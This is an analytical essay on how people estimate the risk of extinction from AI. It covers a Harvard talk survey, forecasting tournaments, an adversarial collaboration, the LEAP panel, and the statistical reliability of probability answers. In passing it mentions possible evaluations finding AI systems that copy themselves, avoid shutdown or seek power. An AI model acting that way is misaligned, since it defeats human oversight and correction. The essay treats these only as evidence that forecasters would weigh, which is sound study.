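|---|---|
| 60% | 52 to 1 |
| 70% | 807 to 1 |
| 83% (fitted to the data) | 3,734 to 1 |
| 90% | 1,618 to 1 |
| Anything from 0 to 100%, equally probable | 588 to 1 |

The last row is the fairest for someone with no prediction. It spreads belief evenly over every possible rate of upward moves and averages the results, so the hypothesis pays a price for all the rates that fit badly. The calculation is

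2³⁵ ÷ (36 × 1,623,160) ≈ 588,

where 1,623,160 is the number of ways to choose which 6 of the 35 movers went down. A person who was sure beforehand that the talk wouldn't lower estimates on balance could spread her belief over 50 to 100% only, and would get about 1,176 to 1.

Every ratio in the table, even 52 to 1, is strong evidence that the upward trend wasn't a fluke, so the choice between 588 and 3,734 makes little practical difference. The choice of hypotheses matters much more, because both figures compare an upward trend with a coin toss, not one cause of the trend with another. Suppose one researcher thinks that good arguments gave each person who changed their answer an 83% chance of raising it, and another thinks that politeness did. Both hypotheses beat the coin toss by 3,734 to 1, but the ratio between them is 1 to 1. The survey contains almost no evidence that favours one explanation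 over the other.

### Persuasion or pressure?

Kestin and Soares had no control group, and the social pressure they acknowledge seems a bigger worry in a lecture hall than on a website, because people in a hall can see how others react to the speaker. Both people on stage co-wrote the study. That doesn't mean they did anything wrong, and the ratio of 3,734 to 1 follows from the counts they published. But the speaker had an obvious interest in showing that his talk worked, and it would have been better for someone with no stake in the result to design the test.

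People who reconsider a hasty first answer should sometimes raise it and sometimes lower it, so reconsideration doesn't easily explain 29 changes in one direction and 6 in the other.

Dropouts probably did not produce the trend either. Forty people answered the first survey but have no matched second answer, and bored or unconvinced listeners may have left early. Among the other 89, 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. To cancel that difference, at least 23 of the 40 would have had to lower their estimates, and more if any of them had raised theirs. The dropouts could still have made the average rise look larger than it was.

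A modest experiment could have separated some of these causes. The talk was part of a series of science book talks, so researchers could have asked the same questions at a lecture on another subject and subtracted any rise there. To reduce the effect of politeness, they could have emailed both audiences a month later, as Alexander did with his readers. Answers that were still higher then, with no speaker present, would have been much more convincing.

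The audience also chose to be there. The event announcement, Harvard Division of Science's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), said that the race to build superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction". Those who came had probably read that sentence or at least the book's title, so even their first answers may reflect some of Soares's message. That would help explain why the median was already 50% before the talk, and why 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. After the event 96% agreed, a difference of about two people. The newcomers, whose answers rose by 12 points, had also chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, so they are a poor guide to how the same talk would affect a random sample of Americans.

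### Does growing confidence mean real belief?

Confidence rose overall after the talk, and it rose more among people whose estimates rose more, with a correlation of 0.29 and a likelihood ratio of 44 to 1. Kestin and Soares take this to suggest that the changes "reflected belief updating", meaning that people really changed their minds.

The idea is reasonable, because a person who has learned something should often feel surer of her answer, while a person who gives a higher estimate to be polite has no particular reason to report more confidence. But a listener who wants to show that she enjoyed the talk may raise her estimate, her confidence and her rating of the issue's importance together, which would create the same correlation.

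Part of it also has a more innocent explanation. Many people use 50% to mean "I have no idea". Someone who moves from 50% to 70% has stopped saying that she doesn't know, so she will tend to report more confidence. She may well have changed her mind, but her confidence rating adds little to what her new estimate already shows.

The six people who lowered their estimates would provide a better test. If the event gave people real information, those who concluded that the danger was smaller should often have become more confident too. If people were just expressing approval of the speaker, confidence should have risen among those who raised their estimates and stayed flat or fallen among those who lowered them. The correlation is positive, as it would be if confidence rose with higher estimates and fell with lower ones, so it doesn't favour the first explanation. Six people are too few to settle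 the matter, and the link is weak anyway, since a correlation of 0.29 means that changes in one answer account for only about 8% of the variation in the other.

### The gap with AI researchers

The audience's median of 50% before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. That ratio is close to meaningless, but Kestin and Soares use comparisons of this kind to show that their respondents were unusually worried to begin with, which is almost certainly true. Grace and colleagues found that only one in ten of the researchers they surveyed gave at least a 25% chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence.

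The description of the catastrophe came from the researchers' survey, but the "unimpeded" clause was new in the Harvard form. A researcher who typed 5% may have been counting on regulation to prevent the worst, whereas people filling in the Harvard form were told to disregard regulation. The researchers also answered in October 2023, more than two years earlier and before many newer AI models came out, and their invitation didn't mention extinction. Even among researchers, the median was 10% when the question was about the inability to control AI, which would cut the factor to five.

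The answer formats also differ. The researchers typed a number, while the Harvard audience chose a range, and 5% is the boundary between the two lowest ranges. If the 89 people in the hall had held exactly the same views as the researchers, their median would have come out as 2.5% or 12.5%, because the form could not record 5%.

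## Experts and superforecasters who argued for months

One evening with Nate Soares raised a Harvard audience's average estimate by 6.4 points. The Forecasting Research Institute allowed much more time for argument in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute offered them money for persuading each other, but few changed their minds.

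### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants. An early post by the institute listed 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) listed 80 experts and 89 superforecasters when it announced its first accuracy results. The later figures are probably a correction, and none of the results below depends on which split is right.

Two analysts decided who counted as an expert from their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. These criteria didn't guarantee technical knowledge of AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, saw only a fraction of the other participants but noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, the technique behind today's AI systems.

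Over four stages, participants discussed their forecasts and written reasons with a team and refined them. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' main arguments. Scott Alexander writes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the institute paid people for arguments that persuaded others, for guessing what other participants would forecast, and for correctly predicting smaller events on the way to a catastrophe, such as a limited nuclear exchange.

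### Rewarding guesses about other people's guesses

Forecasters who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4% would have to wait until 2100 for a prize, and those who put it at 90% could never collect one, because extinction would leave nobody to claim it. Survival would reveal little about whether 3% or 0.4% was the better forecast, since both imply that survival is very likely.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring as a substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes. The organiser randomly divides skilled forecasters into two teams and rewards each team for predicting the other's median forecast. The organiser can score the teams within days, even if the question is about the next century.

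Suppose the five members of one team put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 4% and 10%, so their median is 2%. On the other team, Ann predicts a median of 3% and Ben predicts 10%. If the organiser penalises squared errors, their penalties are

Ann: (0.03 − 0.02)² = 0.0001

Ben: (0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.0064.

Ben's penalty is 64 times Ann's, and Ann wins even if 10% is the better estimate of the danger.

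The method works if forecasters expect each other to be thorough. If Ann believes the other team will study the evidence carefully, she can best guess their answer by doing the same. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing only their own answer.

The scoring can also produce an equilibrium that rewards conformity. Suppose all the forecasters have read that experts put the risk at 5%, and each expects the others to write 5%. Anyone who writes a different number will score worse, even a forecaster whose own research points to 0.5%. The organiser could then mistake their agreement for evidence that the risk is 5%.

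Karger and colleagues recognise this danger and want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. Separating the teams stops them from agreeing on a number, but it doesn't help much if everyone has already seen the same number in the briefing. Their proposal also has forecasters give their own estimate alongside their prediction of the other team's. A dissenter can then give 10% as her own estimate and predict 2% for the other team, so she no longer has to hide her opinion, though only her prediction can earn her anything before 2100.

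In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Earlier research found that such people also tend to predict events well, at least in the short run, which is a reason to trust their estimates more. But they may have scored well because their own estimates were close to the typical ones. People often assume that others think roughly as they do, and a forecaster at 1% who assumes this will come much closer to the typical answer than one at 25%, even without any special skill.

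### Eight times apart after four months

The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. Of the risks they forecast, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. To move from a probability of 0.38% (odds of about 1 to 262) to 3% (about 1 to 32), a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as probable if AI is going to wipe us out as if it isn't. That isn't an enormous amount of evidence, and the experts had months to present it.

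Some of the gap came from different expectations about the technology. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, their median rose to 1%. That is still a third of the experts' figure, which didn't assume AGI, so the groups must also have disagreed about what AGI would do. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become this century, which fits these numbers quite well.

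ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out soon after the tournament. In May 2023 the institute asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to revise their answers, and most didn't. By contrast, Alexander found that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had raised their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% since summer 2022. The institute asked too few forecasters to show that tournament participants were unusually stubborn, but the two sides evidently still disagreed after the new models came out.

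### Why didn't they move?

Karger and colleagues say the result would be puzzling if participants had been ideal reasoners about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants had limited powers of reasoning and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially when their forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

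The pattern in the forecasts is weak evidence for this account, because someone who thinks AI will become lethal only once it far surpasses us would also give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. The errors about other people's forecasts are stronger evidence, since concern about AI doesn't by itself explain them. However, both findings are about the worried participants, so they don't show that the superforecasters, who didn't change their forecasts either, were looking for confirmation.

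Participants often blamed the way the tournament ran. McCluskey thought it spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to concentrate on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He found that the debate was mostly over after a couple of weeks. Another participant said that only about a third of his group joined in at all. A third participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled having a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. He said feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had mostly forgotten his own reasoning.

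These are good reasons to expect little persuasion, but they can't be the whole explanation, because few of even the most active participants changed their minds.

According to a commenter on the announcement, 51% of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If those rates apply to the 169, about 40 experts and 70 superforecasters remained, whichever way round the original numbers were. The remaining experts may have been the most committed to their views. The commenter suggested that anyone willing to spend months on such a strange project would be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone. That could explain why the experts' estimates were higher than the superforecasters', but open-minded people should, if anything, be easier to persuade.

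About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so some of the disagreement may have reflected differences in social circles as much as in expertise. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". There was no comparison group without teams, so it is hard to say how much this mattered.

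The earlier estimates in the briefing may also have anchored participants' forecasts. A participant who put extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others had treated the briefing's 10% as the "doomer" position and didn't want to sound even crazier. This might have kept the experts' median down. But a shared anchor should have pulled the two groups towards the same number, so anchoring doesn't explain why their estimates stayed apart.

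Alexander considered several of these objections and still concluded that the disagreement was real and strong. Before the tournament he had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He reluctantly lowered it to between 20 and 25%, and joked that the participants' own refusal to change their minds allowed him to stop there. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so accuracy hasn't settled the argument so far.

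### A smaller group and a longer argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with AI as the only subject. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried group consisted of domain experts whom the researchers found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

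The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Their main question was whether an existential catastrophe would happen by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

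| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The concerned group's median fell by 5 percentage points and the sceptics' rose by 0.02 points, but each moved by a fifth of its starting value. The concerned group's median went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 167 times.

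Not all of this modest movement came from the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The researchers had also picked people with strongly opposed views, and people with extreme views tend to give more moderate answers when asked again. But such people may also be especially hard to persuade, so the typical expert might have moved further.

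Poor engagement is an unlikely explanation for the continued disagreement. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well and had spent far longer on one subject than tournament participants could. In other fields, scholars who work with their opponents also tend to keep their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

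Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far exceed human ability, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and how well society would respond. Sceptics were also more inclined to think that killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI.

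The two groups agreed much more closely about the long run. The figures of 40% and 30% in the table cover several bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in human well-being. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over a thousand years. Many sceptics still found their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high. One thought the right policy response would be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

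These disagreements reflected different starting assumptions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, like those in Alexander's essays and AI Impacts' short texts. Better arguments of this kind won't do much to persuade someone who distrusts them in general.

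Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked what evidence would change people's minds. They looked for "cruxes", mostly questions with an answer by 2030 that would shift participants' estimates for 2100 as much as possible. Suppose a concerned participant at 25% sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two must average out at her present estimate:

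0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

If they averaged more than 25%, she would already have reason to raise her estimate. A question like this is 5 to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of each group had a question that was at least this informative.

One of the best questions for bringing the groups closer together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics who weren't persuaded by theory said that such a demonstration would change their minds, while the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups only from 22.7 points to about 21.5. One difficulty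 was that the groups were interested in different evidence. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power.

Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would probably take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, though people could also just defer to their friends and colleagues.

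### LEAP, a panel that answers every month

The institute now tracks opinion with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that it plans to run for three years. When the institute announced LEAP in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as mapping the full range of these groups' beliefs about AI and the reasons for them. Unlike the tournament, LEAP isn't designed to make people agree.

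From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel answered questions about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

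The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

By the chain rule, the experts' answers imply a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, though it would be easy to misreport that year as 2050. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the medians of two questions instead of each person's own answers.

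Even that date isn't strictly a forecast of when AGI will arrive, since a machine could meet the definition years before most panellists agreed that it had. LEAP often asks people to predict what the panel will say. This avoids disputes about who decides the answer, but it has caused confusion. In an earlier question, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the closest match. The average expert expected 23% to choose the fastest, and the institute reported this as a 23% probability.

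*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the mistake. A forecaster can be certain that the slowest scenario will fit best and still expect 23% of colleagues to choose the fastest one. The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question is safer to read as a probability, because forecasters estimate the chance that more than half of the panel will agree.

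The institute also asked people in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, how much AI would affect society by 2040. On the answer scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups halved in nine months, although nobody had organised a debate between them. But the question covered both good and bad effects, so the groups could agree on it and still disagree about extinction.

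The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. LEAP also asked in what year AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Zhang and Dafoe found the opposite order in 2018, when the public expected human-level AI decades before researchers did. But LEAP's question was about a much narrower achievement, and AI has changed a great deal since 2018.

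In the next wave, which covered disasters and ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

| Catastrophe from AI by | After slow progress | After rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
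| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The assumptions fix the pace of progress only until 2030, so the 2% for 2100 allows for faster progress after that. These figures are also for a much less extreme event than extinction, the outcome whose likelihood the tournament's participants disagreed about.

Respondents in the same wave also estimated the chance of a far smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The public's lower figure may reflect lower expectations of the technology, since the public wasn't more optimistic about AI in general. In the previous wave, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

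## How reliable the numbers are

The more of these five tests an estimate of AI risk passes, the more trust it deserves. People should give much the same answer when researchers ask them again, and when the question comes in a different format. Their answers should be coherent. For example, nobody should think human-level AI is more likely by 2030 than by 2050. Real arguments should change their estimates more than irrelevant texts do. Finally, their forecasts should prove roughly right once the outcomes are known.

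None of the main studies ran all five tests, and some couldn't measure a shift because they asked people only once.

| Study | Design | Answer format | Size of shift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | One poll of 2,000 Americans | Percentages for fixed years | None measured | Only one format |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | One poll of 2,444 Americans | Words | None measured | Words don't convert into probabilities |
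| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, with wording and format assigned at random | Percentages or years | 17 years between formats for human-level AI | 85% didn't reply |
| Odds survey of college graduates | 912 people asked twice | Percentages, then odds | From 5% to 1 in 15 million | Format and examples changed together |
| Slate Star Codex essays, 2016 | Over 3,000 readers, four essays and a control text | Ratings from 1 to 10 | +0.5 points in concern | Ratings aren't probabilities |
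| Grace and Young, 2024 | 500 Americans, ten arguments and a control text | Text box, slider or buttons | +1.3 percentage points | About 45 readers per text |
| Hoes and Gilardi, 2024 | 10,800 people, headlines or nothing to read | Ratings from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 | +0.25 to +0.31 points in AI's rated capability | Ambiguous question |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | 89 people before and after a talk | Seven ranges | +6.4 percentage points | No control group |
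| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 169 experts and superforecasters over four months | Percentages | Neither side moved materially | Nobody can score the extinction forecasts |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 22 people over eight weeks | Percentages | 25% to 20%, and 0.10% to 0.12% | Few people, chosen for strong views |
| LEAP, 2025 to 2026 | 264 people asked nine months apart | Probabilities for levels of impact | +0.20 levels for experts, +0.39 for superforecasters | AI itself changed in between |

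The shifts are in different units, so readers can't use the table to rank the studies by how persuasive their material was. But by far the largest shift came from a new answer format and a list of rare events, without any argument about AI.

### Do people repeat their answers?

We can think of each survey answer as a belief plus an error, which might come from a careless reading, a misplaced slider or a passing mood. Test-retest reliability is the share of the variation between people's answers that isn't error. It ranges from 0, when all the variation is error, to 1, when people's answers differ only because their beliefs do. If beliefs haven't changed and the errors are unrelated, we can estimate reliability from the correlation between people's first and second answers.

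The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked its LEAP panel how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% gave a second answer within one level of their first, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one level.

Staying within one level is weak evidence of stability, because one level is a large change on this scale. The experts' first average was only 0.36 levels above the superforecasters', so a person could move by more than twice that gap and still count as having stayed close. This also isn't a clean retest, because nine months of AI progress gave people good reasons to revise their forecasts.

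Studies of other subjects have separated noise from real changes more clearly. de Bresser (2019), in *Measuring subjective survival expectations*, compared the same people's answers to two surveys, taken in the same month, about their chances of living to various ages. One survey used a scale from 0 to 10 and the other used percentages. The correlations were between 0.5 and 0.7. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Test-retest reliability of subjective survival expectations*, 20% of the answers were identical, but 61 to 77% were consistent after allowing for rounding.

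People know a lot about their own health and how long their parents lived, but they have no comparable information about superintelligence. We might therefore expect answers about AI to be less reliable, except from people who always give a stock answer such as 5%.

### How much noise there is in a change of mind

Low reliability matters most in before-and-after studies, because each person's change includes the measurement error from both answers. As an illustration, people's estimates of P(doom) might have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and a reliability of 0.7. No AI survey has supplied these figures, though 0.7 is at the top of de Bresser's range.

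The square of the spread, called the variance, is 625. Error makes up 30% of it, or 187.5. The errors in the two answers add up to a variance of 375, so the spread of individual changes is

√375 = 25 × √(2 × 0.3) ≈ 19 points,

even if nobody has changed her mind. Most of these random changes cancel out in a large group. Among 500 people, the average change has a standard error (the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one) of

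19.4 ÷ √500 ≈ 0.9 points.

Grace and Young's average rise of 1.3 points is only 1.5 times this standard error. Chance alone would produce a rise or fall at least that large about 13% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the assumed reliability:

| Assumed reliability | Spread of individual changes | Standard error with 500 people | Rise of 1.3 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
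| 0.5 | 25.0 points | 1.1 points | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 19.4 points | 0.9 points | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 11.2 points | 0.5 points | 2.6 |

Researchers usually want a result to be about two standard errors from zero. The 1.3-point rise would reach that if reliability were above roughly 0.83, which is quite possible. Grace and Young's participants answered twice within minutes, and 65% gave the same number both times, probably in part because they remembered it. So assuming a reliability of 0.7 may overstate the noise in that poll. The individual answers are public, so anyone could replace the assumed spread with the real one.

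If 0.7 is right, a study would need about 1,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 1.3 points. It would need about 7,000 in total if half of them were in a control group that didn't read the argument.

Noise also makes extreme answers drift towards the average. With an average of 24% and a reliability of 0.7, people who first say 80% will say about

24 + 0.7 × (80 − 24) = 63%

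the next time, on average, without having read anything. This complicates the question of whether the experts' 5% pulled down the estimates of Grace and Young's participants. High answers would have fallen anyway, so the fall counts as evidence only if it is larger than the fall among people who read about music.

### Fifties, fives and tens

Surveying more people can't remove errors that many people make in the same direction. The best-studied example is the answer "50%", which people give far too often in surveys about all kinds of events.

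Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, noticed that surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, had suspiciously many answers of 50%. In two studies of their own, this excess appeared when people could write any number but disappeared when they chose from a scale with explicit options. Fischhoff and De Bruin concluded that some people write 50% to mean "fifty-fifty", in the everyday sense of having no idea.

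*Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) tested this more directly by asking 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next 10 years, and then whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't know. People said they didn't know more often after answering 50% than after giving other answers. People with little education or low numeracy (skill with numbers) gave 50% as their answer more often, and their greater tendency to say they didn't know accounted for the link. Answers that people said reflected not knowing were also less closely related to age, illness and visits to specialists, so they were worse measures of actual risk.

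Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, detects uninformative answers without asking people to admit to them. In the survey he used, people first gave the lowest and highest values that a $1,000 investment might have in a year. Someone who said $600 and $1,100 would then have to give the chance that it would be worth more than $500. Her answer should be close to 100%, because she has just said that the investment couldn't fall below $600. If she says 50%, she isn't using the belief she has just described. Gouret calculates that at least 65% of the 50% answers contained no information.

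He also found that 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers. The rest were mostly other round numbers, so removing the 50s would leave those in the data and discard some honest estimates.

Not everyone agrees that 50 usually means "don't know". Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans that had asked the same people the same four questions up to seven times. Their model could explain almost all the 50s as rounding for every question except the chance of a health problem that would limit the person's work. But the model allows people to round to the nearest 50, and an answer rounded that coarsely gives little information, because the person may believe anything from 25% to 75%.

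Milder rounding is nearly universal. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) examined seven waves of the same survey, from 2002 to 2014. One question was about the chance of a US economic depression within 10 years, a distant event that people can't control. Of more than 50,000 responses to this question, 23% were 50%, another 15% were 0 or 100%, and only about 1% weren't multiples of 5.

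People can be more precise when an event seems unlikely, which is mildly encouraging for surveys about extinction. When asked for the chance that they would have to pay at least $8,000 in medical costs in the next year, only 8% of respondents said 50%, and 7% gave a figure near one end of the scale that wasn't a multiple of 5. About half of the respondents rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle, while only 5% did the opposite. Those with more education and higher cognitive scores also rounded less.

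Answers of 50% from people who have no idea can distort the average a lot. If 80 out of 100 people put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, and the other 20 have no idea and write 50%, the mean is 14%, almost three times what anyone with an opinion believes. If all 100 then read an article about AI and 10 of the 20 decide that 5% sounds about right, the mean falls by 4.5 points. The article seems to have reassured people, when it has given 10 of them their first opinion. If an article instead led 10 people to change a careless 5% to 50%, the mean would rise by 4.5 points and the article would seem to have alarmed people.

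A follow-up question would help show what people mean when they answer 50%. Gouret describes one in the 2008 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, which asked people who had answered 50% about share prices whether they thought a rise and a fall were equally likely or they were just unsure. Kestin and Soares's confidence ratings could serve a similar purpose if researchers reported the estimates of confident and unsure people separately.

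### Coherence across dates

The chance that something happens by 2050 must be at least as high as the chance that it happens by 2030. Most people follow this rule, but some break it even for familiar events. In *Touching beliefs*, a survey that collected probabilities on touchscreens, 9% of respondents broke this rule when asked for the chance that they would go to market in the next 2 days and in the next 2 weeks.

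The group figures for AI are in the right order. For example, the median chances that LEAP's experts gave for an AI catastrophe rise from 2030 to 2050 and again to 2100. This is a weak test, because medians can rise even when some individuals contradict themselves, and people who see all the dates together can put their numbers in order without thinking much about any of them.

Getting the sizes right is harder. If the chance of a disaster is f each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in T years is

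1 − (1 − f)^T.

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of happening at least once in a century. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe two common shortcuts for estimating this figure. Adding the yearly chances gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low. They note that people generally underestimate how fast risk builds up.

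AI researchers may have made this mistake. Grace and colleagues got a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment whether or not the question set a limit of 100 years, and the share giving at least 10% was only a little higher without the limit. These answers would be consistent if the researchers thought that nearly all the danger would come in the first century. But many of them may have had a general feeling that the risk was about 5% and paid little attention to the period.

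The answers are more clearly inconsistent across questions about different events. In the same survey, the estimated date for machines that can do every task was 69 years earlier than the date for machines that can do every job, and the median probability of losing to AI in one particular way was higher than the median for losing to it in any way.

The evidence is mixed on whether poor numeracy is to blame. According to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, two earlier studies pointed to different conclusions about whether more numerate people give more coherent probabilities. AI researchers are presumably very numerate, yet their probabilities were still incoherent.

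### Do real arguments beat control texts?

Alexander's essays raised ratings more than his control text did, and the difference was still there after a month. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe also raised ratings compared with reading nothing. These are the best results on this test, but both studies used rating scales, so we can't use them to work out how many percentage points an argument adds to a probability estimate.

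Grace and Young had both probabilities and a control text, but only about 45 people read about music. Using the illustrative noise from above, the difference between those 45 and the 455 or so who read real arguments has a standard error of

19.4 × √(1/455 + 1/45) ≈ 3 points.

The real arguments' effect would have had to exceed the music text's by about 6 points, several times their average effect, to be clearly detectable. Even with a reliability of 0.9, the difference would have had to be about 3.5 points. The 6.4-point rise at Harvard might have been large enough to detect in a poll like this, but Kestin and Soares had no control group to compare it with.

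### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Accuracy is the only test that compares forecasts with actual events rather than with another survey. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

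Early forecasts about AI scored fairly well. From December 2018 to December 2019, the forecasting site Metaculus ran a tournament with 100 questions about AI, and its users made 2,700 predictions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved by then. Many others were still open, and questions that resolve within a year are likely to be easier.

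The later record is worse. In 2022, the experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also predicted how well AI would do in mathematics and on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
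|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

A single surprise doesn't prove a forecast wrong, since events given a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. But all four outcomes were surprises in the same direction, and the superforecasters were more surprised each time.

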